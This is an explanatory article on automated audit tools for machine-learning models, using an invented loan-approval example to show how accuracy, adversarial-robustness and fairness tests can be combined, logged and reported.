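# Automated audit tools for machine-learning models: combining accuracy, adversarial and fairness tests

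## What a model audit is and what its three tests measure

An automated audit tool is software that runs a set of tests on a machine-learning model and records whether the results meet criteria set beforehand. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from example data. Because no programmer wrote the rule, people can learn little about how the model will behave from reading its code and have to test it instead. A combined tool measures how often the model is right (accuracy), how often it stays right when someone alters the input to mislead it (adversarial robustness), and how its decisions and mistakes fall on different groups of people (fairness). A separate part of the tool, called a test module, makes each measurement.

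### Tests, evaluations and audits

A test is a single procedure that produces a result, such as running a model on 1,000 past loan applications and counting its correct answers. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines testing as any activity designed to reveal differences between how a system behaves and how it should behave. Evaluation is a broader term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it.

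An audit is a systematic assessment of a model or system against stated criteria that ends in a reasoned conclusion. Tests supply part of the evidence. The auditee is the organisation whose model is being audited. An acceptance criterion is the result, fixed before testing, that the model must reach for a claim about it to be accepted, such as "at least 80% accuracy on last year's applications".

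Writers disagree about whether an audit must be independent by definition. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, quote a software-engineering standard that calls an audit "an independent evaluation". Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also say an audit should be systematic, independent and evidence-based. Usage is much looser, though. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that people commonly call any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, and Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, write that work called an audit still often lacks independent oversight. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better term when a product team checks its own model. By that standard, developers who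 run an automated tool on their own model have produced an evaluation, however many tests the tool contains. An audit also needs someone to ask whether these were the right tests and to reason from the results to a conclusion.

The audited organization's own staff carry out an internal audit, and outsiders carry out an external one. Raji and colleagues point out that internal auditors can see training data and intermediate versions of the model, and can act before launch. External auditors have mostly examined systems already in use from the outside. However, Verma and colleagues report that the public does not regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the results.

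What an auditor can find also depends on access, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort into types in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. (Grey-box access is a partial view of the inside, for instance the probabilities behind each output.)

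The three test modules differ in the access they need. An auditor with suitable test cases needs only black-box access to measure accuracy, compare groups, and attack the model by hand or by repeated querying. The stronger attacks require white-box access because they use gradients, which measure how a small change in each input value would change the output. Tracing a lopsided approval rate back to the training data requires outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which is compatible with treating it as the minimum.

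### Where the practice came from

Model auditing has three ancestors: software testing, social-science studies of discrimination, and financial audit.

Software testers compare a program's output with the output it should have given. The developer of ordinary software usually knows that output in advance, but for a machine-learning model someone has to supply the correct answers, often by paying people to label data. Nobody expects the model to get every answer right, so the requirement is a rate of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues collected 144 papers on testing such systems up to 2019. About 85% of the papers dated from 2016 or later, and 93 centred on correctness and robustness.

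The practice of comparing groups comes from earlier studies of discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic organisations worked with researchers to document discrimination before civil-rights law forbade it. In the 1970s the US housing department sponsored large audits in which real people looked for homes, and the findings influenced federal policy. Later researchers moved to written applications, which are cheaper and easier to control. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four invented résumés each, and employers called back white applicants markedly more often than Black applicants with equivalent résumés.

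Those studies were experiments in which the researcher changed only the name on the résumé, so a difference in callbacks had one likely cause. A fairness module that compares approval rates in past data gives weaker evidence about cause, because the applicants in the two groups differ in many ways besides their group, and the comparison alone cannot show which difference matters.

Software became a target of audits early on. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, describes the case of SABRE, American Airlines' booking system for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept dropping out of SABRE's search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".

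The idea of examining records and controls as well as results comes from financial audit. Raji and colleagues write that when companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer". A corporate scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems directly. The argument over black-box access to models is also largely about whether auditors need to examine the system directly. A major difference is that a company under financial audit must hand over its data, whereas AI auditors, as Metaxa notes, typically work without the cooperation of the company they are studying.

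### Accuracy and the errors behind it

One invented example illustrates all the measures. A lender tested a model on 1,000 past applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, and knew whether each would repay. (A real lender would know this only for the people it lent to.) The model's decisions were as follows.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused | Total |
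|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 378 | 42 | 54 | 126 | 600 |
| Group B | 160 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 400 |
| All | 538 | 82 | 94 | 286 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, meaning approvals of people who would repay and refusals of people who would default. Here it is (538 + 286) / 1,000, or 82.4%. It is 84% in group A (504 of 600) and 80% in group B (320 of 400). Zhang and colleagues call this empirical correctness to distinguish it from what people really care about, the chance of being right on future cases. Accuracy on the test data estimates that chance, with some sampling error.

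Accuracy counts every mistake alike, and the people involved do not. The 94 approved defaulters cost the lender money, while the 82 refused repayers lose a loan they deserved. Three further rates keep the mistakes apart:

- Precision is the share of approvals that turn out well: 538 of 632, or 85.1%.
- The true positive rate is the share of deserving cases that the model accepts: 538 of 620, or 86.8%.
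- The false positive rate is the share of undeserving cases that it accepts: 94 of 380, or 24.7%.

A model that approved everyone would have a true positive rate of 100% and an accuracy of 62%, so none of these figures is enough to judge a model on its own.

Calibration applies to the scores that many models produce before a cut-off turns them into decisions. If a score of 0.7 is meant as a 70% chance of repayment, the scores are calibrated when about 70 in every 100 applicants with that score repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applies this idea across groups to scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. The loan table records only decisions, so it can't show whether the model's scores are calibrated.

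### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. An attacker who can change anything will always win, so a model's robustness can only be judged against a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change in the input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of any claim of robustness, because without one no experiment could properly contradict the claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that attack success rates are not directly comparable when the threat models or objectives differ.

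For the loan model, suppose stated income and stated debts may each change by up to 2%. Changes that small do not affect whether the person would repay, so the right decision stays the same. If the model's decision changes, it is wrong on either the original or the altered figures.

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the model still gets right under the worst change the threat model allows:

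$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,D(x_i,\,x')\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ applications, $y_i$ is the right decision on it, and $f(x')$ is the model's decision on an altered version $x'$. $D$ measures how far the altered version is from the original, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. The bracket equals 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum selects the worst allowed version, so a single successful change makes the whole case count as 0. The sum averages over all the cases. Carlini and colleagues express the same idea in terms of loss, as the average of the worst loss within the allowed distance. When the loss counts errors, their quantity is one minus robust accuracy. Because the unaltered application is one of the allowed versions, robust accuracy can never be higher than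 ordinary accuracy.

In the example, 444 decisions in group A and 240 in group B stay correct under every allowed change. Robust accuracy is therefore 684 of 1,000, or 68.4%.

Random testing is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Searching deliberately for failures works better, but for most models the exact worst case takes too much computation to find. An audit tool instead runs particular attacks and reports how often the model withstands them. This figure is an upper estimate of the model's worst-case performance, since a better attack can only lower it.

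Robust accuracy also counts changes in both directions, which suits some purposes but not others. A lender worried only about fraud would count just the refusals that become approvals, because a fraudster has no use for the opposite change. Similarly, the makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A lender worried about typing errors in the forms should count changes in both directions.

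### Fairness measures

Most fairness measures take a rate from the table and compare it between groups.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Comparison | Measure it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 432 of 600, 72% | 200 of 400, 50% | ratio 0.69 | Impact ratio |
| True positive rate | 378 of 420, 90% | 160 of 200, 80% | 10 points | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | 54 of 180, 30% | 40 of 200, 20% | 10 points | Equalised odds, together with the true positive rate |
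| Precision | 378 of 432, 87.5% | 160 of 200, 80% | 7.5 points | Predictive parity |

The impact ratio is the rate at which one group receives the favourable outcome, divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, mention the "80% rule" from the legal literature, which sets a threshold of 0.8 for this ratio. The loan model falls short at 0.69, but a perfect model would too. If it approved exactly the people who would repay, it would accept 70% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.71. A low impact ratio is therefore a good reason to look further, but it proves little by itself. Hardt and colleagues object that requiring equal approval rates would rule out a perfect model, and that a lender could meet the requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

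Hardt and colleagues propose comparing people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group, so people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan. The loan model refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in group B, twice the 10% it refuses in group A, which gives an equal opportunity gap of 10 points. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates. The model fails this test too, since a future defaulter in group A is more likely to get a loan than one in group B. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would satisfy both conditions. But both rely on the recorded outcomes being correct, so if past discrimination shaped those records, it also biases the measures.

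Predictive parity requires equal precision. In the same 1,000 decisions, approved applicants in group B repay less often than approved applicants in group A. Judged by precision alone, the model could therefore seem too lenient towards group B, while its true positive rates suggest that it is too harsh. Chouldechova describes a similar real dispute over COMPAS, a tool for scoring defendants. The news organisation ProPublica found unequal error rates between Black and white defendants, and the vendor replied by showing that the tool satisfied predictive parity.

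Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires that similar people receive similar treatment. It assigns any two people a distance $d(x,y)$ from 0 to 1, and their chances of each outcome may differ by no more than that distance. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. To set the distances, somebody has to decide which applicants count as similar for a loan. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil-rights organisation might propose it.

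Individual fairness is similar to robustness. Suppose two applicants differ only in income, by 2%, and the model approves one and refuses the other. A security tester would count this as a successful attack, and the refused applicant would consider it unfair.

### What the combined measurement adds

Suppose the lender commissions three separate reports on the loan model. The accuracy report gives 82.4% overall, with 84% in group A and 80% in group B, a 4-point difference that might not trouble anyone. The robustness report gives 68.4%. The fairness report gives an impact ratio of 0.69 and an equal opportunity gap of 10 points, both measured on unaltered applications.

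None of the three test results includes robust accuracy by group, which is 74% in group A (444 of 600) and 60% in group B (240 of 400). The gap between the groups is 14 points under attack, up from 4 points without it. Small changes to the inputs overturn 60 of the 504 correct decisions in group A, about 12%, and 80 of the 320 in group B, or 25%, which is about twice the rate.

A careful reader couldn't work this out from the three reports either, because they give the total number of correct decisions the attack overturned, 140, but not how many were in each group. Group B would have come out 19 points ahead if all 140 had been in group A, and 39 points behind if all had been in group B. The 68.4% figure is consistent with both cases and any split in between. To find out which group fared worse, the tool has to run the attack on the same applicants it used for the fairness test and record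 each applicant's group with the result.

The gap matters once the lender sets acceptance criteria. If it requires 80% accuracy and 65% robust accuracy, the model as a whole passes both. The same criteria can then be applied to each subgroup, meaning a defined part of the test data on which the tool reports separately. Group B just reaches the accuracy criterion but misses the robustness criterion by 5 points, so it is a failure mode, which is a subgroup or type of input on which performance falls below the acceptance criterion.

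Such a gap could arise if more of group B's scores lie close to the approval cut-off, perhaps because the training data held fewer people like them. Small changes would then tip more of their decisions. The same uncertainty could also lead the model to reject creditworthy applicants in group B even without those changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the root causes of properties such as correctness, robustness and fairness are not strictly independent, although they think each property deserves its own test. The basic case for a combined tool is that it measures each property separately but on the same cases, so that someone can cross-tabulate the results. The invented figures show only that separate reports can hide a gap of this size, and experiments are needed to find out how often real models have one.

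## The modules of an integrated audit tool

An audit with a combined tool follows a fixed order. People first write down their claims about the model and which results would uphold each claim. The tool then connects to the model, loads test data, runs its three modules on the same cases, combines the results, and writes a log and a report. *Method and a System for Testing Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Elovici, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021), a patent application for the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom, describes much of this arrangement. Its system tests for bias, adversarial attacks and leaks of private data. The reference design below takes parts from this system and from research on the separate modules.

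```text
claims = read_claims()                # criteria fixed before testing
model  = connect(file_or_interface)   # notes what access is available
data   = load(test_set_version)
start_log(claims, model, data, settings, seeds)
data   = remove_leaked_cases(data)

for case in data:
    right  = (model(case) == case.answer)
    robust = right
    for attack in attacks_possible(model):
        altered = attack(model, case, threat_model)
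        if feasible(altered) and model(altered) != case.answer:
            robust = False
    pair_differs = (model(case) != model(matched_copy(case)))
    log(case.id, case.group, right, robust, pair_differs)

for claim in claims:
    log(claim, "upheld" or "not upheld" or "not tested")
write_report()
```

The log line inside the first loop stores each case's group next to its results, which the cross-module tests depend on.

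### Claims, adapter and data store

A usable claim names the measure, the data and the threshold. A robustness claim also needs a threat model. The lender with the 1,000 test applications might commit to these:

| Claim | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|
| The model's decisions are usually right | Accuracy of at least 80%, overall and in each group |
| Small changes to stated income and debts rarely overturn a right decision | Robust accuracy of at least 65% for changes of up to 2%, overall and in each group |
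| Creditworthy people have similar chances in both groups | Equal opportunity gap of at most 5 points |
| Changing an applicant's group, or details that stand in for it, rarely changes the decision | At most 10 changed decisions in 1,000 |

Elovici and colleagues attach a similar policy to every project, with a minimum score a model needs for certification. Their report also gives each project a total score. A total is risky because a good result on one property can make up for a bad result on another, so a tool should compare each claim with its own threshold. The tool also needs "not tested" as a possible verdict so that a skipped test isn't mistaken for a passed one.

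The adapter is a small program that gives every module the same way to query the model, whether the model is a file on the tester's computer or a service on someone else's. It should cover every step from application form to decision, including the code that rescales the numbers and the cut-off that turns scores into approvals, because applicants fill in the form and don't set the model's internal inputs directly.

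The adapter also records whether the model returns decisions, scores or gradients, because this determines which attacks can run. Financial firms often use models made of many decision trees, which have no gradients. A gradient-based attack on such a model changes nothing, so a tool that counted the result would wrongly report perfect robustness. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of robustness tests for fraud and credit models, treats these results as missing and evaluates tree models with black-box attacks.

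The data store holds the test sets and every version of the model. In the Deutsche Telekom design, each version links to its parent, so developers can go back if a change makes things worse. All projects share the datasets, and developers revise a model and retest it until it passes. This is convenient, but each time developers adjust a model after seeing its test results, the model fits that test set a little better, and its score rises without any real improvement. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this test-set erosion and recommends locking the test set away and replacing it once people have reused it. An audit tool therefore needs a working test set for everyday use and a sealed one for the final run.

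### The accuracy module

The accuracy module compares decisions with known answers on held-out data, meaning cases not used to build the model. Much of its work is checking for data leakage, which occurs when developers build a model with information that would not be available for a real prediction. Leakage usually inflates the test result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a running survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by the same researchers, re-examined studies that predict civil wars. It found that every paper claiming complex models beat a decades-old statistical method failed to reproduce because of leakage, and that nobody could have spotted the errors by reading the papers.

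Exact duplicates are the easiest leak to find. A tool can hash each record into a short fingerprint and look for test records whose fingerprints also occur in the training data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), a study of a well-known time-series archive, did this after replacing all missing values with one fixed marker, so identical gaps produced identical fingerprints. It also looked for duplicates with conflicting labels. Near-duplicates are harder to find because someone has to decide how similar two records must be to count as duplicates, as *bioLeak* (2026) points out.

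Two different records can still come from the same person. If someone applied for a loan twice, and one application is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model may do well on the test by recognising the applicant. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* checked for shared subjects, devices and recording sessions, and marked a dataset as "unknown" when there was no evidence either way. An audit tool should do the same. In the loan example, suppose the lender drew 1,037 applications and the tool removed 37 whose applicants were also in the training data, leaving the 1,000.

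Splitting the lender's records at random causes another leak, because the model learns from some applications that are later than the ones in the test. Training on earlier years and testing on the last one avoids this. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* examined 129 datasets with a time order and found that random splitting raised AUC by 0.023 on average where the data changed over time, and by almost nothing elsewhere. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) The average effect is small, but a random split can't reveal it, because it mixes earlier and later records.

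Some fields reveal the outcome because they are recorded after the decision. For example, the number of reminder letters sent to a borrower predicts default very well, but no lender knows it on the day of the application. A tool can flag fields that predict the outcome suspiciously well or have a date later than the decision, and a person then has to judge them. Other programs, such as the editor plugin in *LeakageDetector* (2025), search for the problem in the code that builds the model.

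All these checks need outside-the-box access to the training data or the code. An auditor without this access can't rule out leakage in an old test set and would do better to collect cases that arose after the developers finished the model.

On clean data, the module reports accuracy and error rates overall and for each subgroup, with the number of cases behind each figure. It then checks calibration by sorting cases into bands by score and comparing each band's average score with the share who repaid. If a band contains 50 applicants from group B with an average score of 0.70 and 31 of them repay, the observed rate is 62%, so the scores in that band are on average 8 percentage points too high. The module needs to check each group separately, because scores that are too high for one group and too low for another can look well calibrated in the combined data.

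### The adversarial module

An attack on the loan model means little unless an applicant could carry it out. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, notes that credit applicants can alter some of the fields, while others come from the lender's own processing. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reviews the restrictions that researchers have put on attacks. These cover which fields can change, the type and range of each value, and the relations between fields. In a loan application, the monthly instalment follows from the amount $P$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

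$$\text{instalment} = \frac{P\,r(1+r)^{n}}{(1+r)^{n}-1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the instalment to 300 and changes nothing else, the loan's terms no longer agree, and a simple check would reject the form before it reached the model.

The tool should also keep protected attributes, such as race and sex, fixed during an attack. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) counted how many adversarial examples altered these fields in standard datasets. A decision that changes with the applicant's sex is a serious finding, but the fairness module should report it.

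The point at which the tool applies these restrictions greatly affects how many successful attacks it finds. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on real consumer loans and compared two approaches with the same limit on the size of changes. When they ran an ordinary attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they repaired the record after every step and changed only fields that a borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3. Filtering afterwards had made the model look safe because the attack rarely produced valid records.

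Restrictions can also show that a model is safer than it looks. On a dataset of online payments, repairing records raised the number of successful valid attacks from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the fields outside an attacker's control cut it to 4.3, because that model relied mostly on information that attackers couldn't change. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) lists borrowers' incentives and the lender's own verification among the factors that even these restrictions leave out. A lender that checks payslips, for instance, could reasonably set a tighter limit on changes to income.

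#### Attacking with decisions alone

With black-box access, the tool can look for the boundary where the decision changes. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced for images, needs nothing except the model's final decision. For an applicant whom the model correctly refuses, it works as follows:

1. Start with an altered application that the model approves, however different it is from the original.
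2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original about the same, and then a small step towards the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the new version if the model still approves it, and otherwise go back.
4. Adjust the step lengths. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the approval, shorten them. If half or more do, lengthen them.
5. Stop when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

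The result is an approved application close to the original. If it lies within the limits of the threat model, the attack has succeeded.

This method wastes queries, because it learns nothing from the steps it discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the discarded steps as well. Their attack starts with an approved version and repeatedly halves the line between it and the original until it has a point $x_t$ very near the boundary. It then tries $B$ small random changes around that point and averages them:

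$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Each $u_b$ is a random direction, $\delta$ is a small distance, and $\phi$ is +1 if the model approves the changed application and −1 if it refuses. Directions that lead to approval count positively and the others negatively, so the average points into the region of approval. The attack moves that way, halving the step if the model refuses the result, and then searches for the boundary again on the line back to the original application. Each round usually ends closer to the original than the one before. In a test on small colour images with 1,000 queries per image, the typical change was 0.56 on the paper's distance scale, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

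Attacking the loan model would take 824,000 queries, at 1,000 for each of the 824 decisions it got right. The wrong decisions don't need attacking because they already count as failures. Chen and colleagues mention a Google image service that allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and at that rate the run would take more than seven and a half hours.

Both attacks also need to be adapted for tabular data. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran HopSkipJump on a model that detects network intrusions. The attack changed 81.8% of the model's decisions, but most of the altered records were invalid, with values as high as 247,739 in fields that can only hold 0 or 1. When the researchers forced the altered records into a valid form, the share of changed decisions fell to 42.9%.

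#### Attacking with gradients

With white-box access, the tool can calculate which way to change each field. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The loss $L$ grows as the output of the model with parameters $\theta$ moves away from the right answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss responds to each input. The attack raises or lowers each input by a step of size $\alpha$, using the gradient's sign to choose the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_S$ then pulls the result back into $S$, the set of changes the threat model allows.

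For example, a creditworthy applicant has an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000, and the attack may change each by up to 2%. If the loss grows when income falls and debts rise, the attack moves both figures in those directions in steps of 0.5%. The first step gives an income of 39,800 and debts of 10,050. After four steps the figures reach their limits, 39,200 and 10,200, and the projection undoes any further move in that direction. The attack has succeeded if the model now rejects the application. The tool repeats the attack from several random starting points within the limits, because a single path can get stuck.

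Zeng and colleagues add the restrictions on feasible changes to each step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\text{valid}}\Big(\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(t)} + m\odot\Delta^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

$\Delta^{(t)}$ is the proposed step, and $m$ is a list with a 1 for each field the applicant can change and a 0 for each frozen field. Multiplying them entry by entry removes the forbidden changes. $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ enforces the size limit, and $\Pi_{\text{valid}}$ repairs the record, for instance by recalculating the instalment. The repair comes last and can push a value back over the size limit, so the tool should check all the restrictions again afterwards.

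#### Combining attacks

Projected gradient descent can fail on a model that is easy to attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify two causes. First, a fixed step size that suits one model may not suit another. Second, when a model is extremely confident, the computer can round the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Their version halves the step when progress stalls and uses a loss that does not depend on the model's confidence. They also combine it with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

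The tool counts a case as robust only if every attack on it fails, because an attacker can choose the method and needs only one success. Suppose one attack overturns 100 of the loan model's right decisions and another overturns 95, with 55 overturned by both. Robust accuracy would be 72.4% against the first attack alone and 72.9% against the second alone. Together the attacks overturn 140 decisions, so robust accuracy is 68.4%.

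Averaging over attacks can give a much higher robustness score than taking the worst case. Silva and colleagues score robustness from 0 to 100, and their intrusion detector got 65 when they averaged over methods but 13 when they used only the most effective method for each goal. One of the averaged methods had not changed any of the detector's decisions. Adding ineffective attacks like this raises a model's average score but doesn't affect its worst-case score.

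Natural corruptions, such as noise and blur in photographs, need a separate test from attacks because nobody chooses them to cause a mistake. The tool should draw them at random, at several levels of severity, and report average accuracy at each level. For the loan model, they would include swapped digits, blank fields and a monthly income entered as a yearly one. *AI-Compass* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) similarly puts mutations that simulate real-world conditions in its module for basic performance and attacks in another. If a tool mixed the two, a reader couldn't tell whether a low score meant the model was open to fraud or coped badly with typing errors.

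### The fairness module

The group measures take little extra work because the module calculates the impact ratio, the equal opportunity gap and the other comparisons from the accuracy module's results, split by group. These comparisons show that groups fare differently, but not why.

Matched pairs test more directly whether a protected attribute causes a decision. The tool copies an application, changes only the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. The résumé experiments use the same idea, but a program can run the test for every applicant at almost no cost. Zhang and colleagues cite a testing technique called Themis, which detected models discriminating by race, gender or marital status against up to 77.2% of the people in the datasets tested.

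The simple version can miss a model that treats groups differently through other details. Many lenders leave race and sex out of their models, so changing those fields can't change a decision and the model passes automatically. The model may still use a postcode or type of job that stands in for the group. A better pair also changes these details to values typical of the other group, much as the résumé researchers used names. Someone then has to decide which details are stand-ins and which are legitimate reasons for a decision, and the report should list those choices. In the loan example, changing the group alone alters no decisions, but changing the postcode as well alters 31 in 1,000, which is more than the 10 the lender allowed.

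Past applicants may not include the combinations that a model treats worst, so the module can also search for pairs. It generates many plausible applications at random, tries each one with every value of the protected attribute, and keeps those where the decision changes. It then makes small changes to the other fields of those applications, since similar applications often get similar treatment. If gradients are available, it can use them to move applications towards the cut-off, where a small difference is most likely to change the decision. The pairs it finds are useful examples for developers, but their number does not show how common the problem is, because a longer search finds more of them. Estimating that requires a random sample of real applicants.

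The lender often doesn't know which groups its applicants belong to. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the tester sets the attribute. For other tests, the lender can ask applicants to volunteer the information and keep the answers away from the people and models that make decisions, although those who answer may differ from those who don't. It can also estimate each person's group, for example from surname and address, but errors in the estimates can hide a gap. Suppose the estimates are wrong for a random 20% of people in each group. The group labelled A would contain about 480 people from A and 80 from B, with an approval rate of about 69%. The group labelled B would contain 320 from B and 120 from A, with a rate of 56%. The impact ratio would be 0.81 instead of 0.69, so the model would appear to meet the 80% rule. Errors that aren't random can distort the result in either direction.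 The lender should therefore collect true labels for at least a small sample to check the estimates.

### Cross-module tests on the loan model

Because the tool stores every result by case, it can combine results from different modules. Of the 140 correct decisions that the attacks overturned, 92 were approvals that became refusals (42 in group A and 50 in group B) and 48 were refusals that became approvals (18 in group A and 30 in group B). The tool also reruns the model with random errors of up to 2% in the two fields.

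| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| Accuracy with random errors | 83.5% | 78% | 5.5 |
| Accuracy under attacks that turn refusals into approvals | 81% | 72.5% | 8.5 |
| Robust accuracy, any allowed change | 74% | 60% | 14 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| True positive rate, any allowed change | 80% | 55% | 25 |

The last row is the most worrying. Under the worst allowed changes, only 55% of creditworthy people in group B would still get a loan, compared with 80% in group A. Honest mistakes are rarely the worst possible ones, though, and random errors lower group B's accuracy by only 2 points.

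Only one of the lender's four claims holds, the one about accuracy. Robust accuracy in group B is below the 65% criterion, the equal opportunity gap is twice the limit, and too many matched pairs get different decisions. If the lender had written its robustness claim about fraud alone, the model would have met it, with robust accuracy of 77.6% overall and 72.5% in group B. The claim therefore has to include the threat model before anyone runs a test, because afterwards it would be tempting to choose the version that passes.

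The tool can also test whether group B does worse because more of its applications lie close to the cut-off. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that overturns each decision, and the tool can log the size of that change. If the changes are typically much smaller for group B, that would support this explanation.

For such comparisons to be fair, the tool must attack both groups with the same number of queries and restarts. The units of the limit also matter. A limit of 500 on changes to income is 1% for someone who earns 50,000 and 2.5% for someone who earns 20,000, so the poorer group would face a stronger attack in relative terms. A percentage limit avoids this but allows larger absolute changes for richer applicants. The lender should be able to explain its choice.

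### The log, the report and reruns

For someone else to repeat a run, the log has to hold:

- the exact versions of the model, the test data, the code that prepares the data and the software libraries, with a hash of each file
- the approval cut-off, the claims and their criteria
- the random seeds, which fix the sequence of "random" choices a program makes
- the settings of each attack, including limits, step sizes, restarts, queries, frozen fields and validity rules
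- the definition of each group and where the labels came from
- the result for every case, and every run that crashed, timed out or gave an unwelcome answer

Results can vary widely with the random seed. Zeng and colleagues repeated each experiment with three seeds. On a dataset where only 0.17% of card payments were fraudulent, one model's score under attack for ranking fraud above normal payments averaged 0.598, with a standard deviation of 0.262. Reporting only the best run could have made the model look much stronger. An audit also needs a record of failed runs, because an attack that crashes finds no adversarial examples, and the model would otherwise appear to have withstood it.

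Zeng and colleagues log most of the technical items on this list for each run, along with the validity rules that altered records broke and the running time. Ordinary projects log less. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 open-source projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Only 118 of the 5,733 calls they found to specialist software libraries (2.1%) concerned fairness, and the developers did not log fairness measures. Teams that already record accuracy automatically could record fairness results the same way. However, a detailed log contains personal data and working attacks, so access to it should be limited.

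The report is a shorter document for decision-makers. For each claim, it gives the criterion, the result and the verdict, and it lists the failure modes with a few examples. It should also state which tests did not run and why. Elovici and colleagues include a coverage figure, the share of available tests that the tool has run. Even 100% coverage means only that the tool has run every attack in its own collection, and an attacker may know others. The developer decides, under its own rules, whether a failed claim should stop a release.

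Results expire when something they depend on changes. The Deutsche Telekom system lets developers rerun the set of tests that a model last failed, to confirm that a repair worked. That isn't enough. As Zhang and colleagues explain, regression testing must also check that the repair has not caused new problems, and a change that improves robustness may well alter approval rates. A sensible set of rules would be:

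| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters, its training data or the code that prepares inputs | Everything, including leakage checks |
| The approval cut-off | Everything except leakage checks and calibration |
| A new attack becomes known, or applicants can now edit a field that used to be fixed | The adversarial module and cross-module tests, also for models that passed before |
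| Someone corrects or adds group labels | Comparisons between groups, using the stored results |
| Applicants or economic conditions have changed | Everything, on fresh test data |

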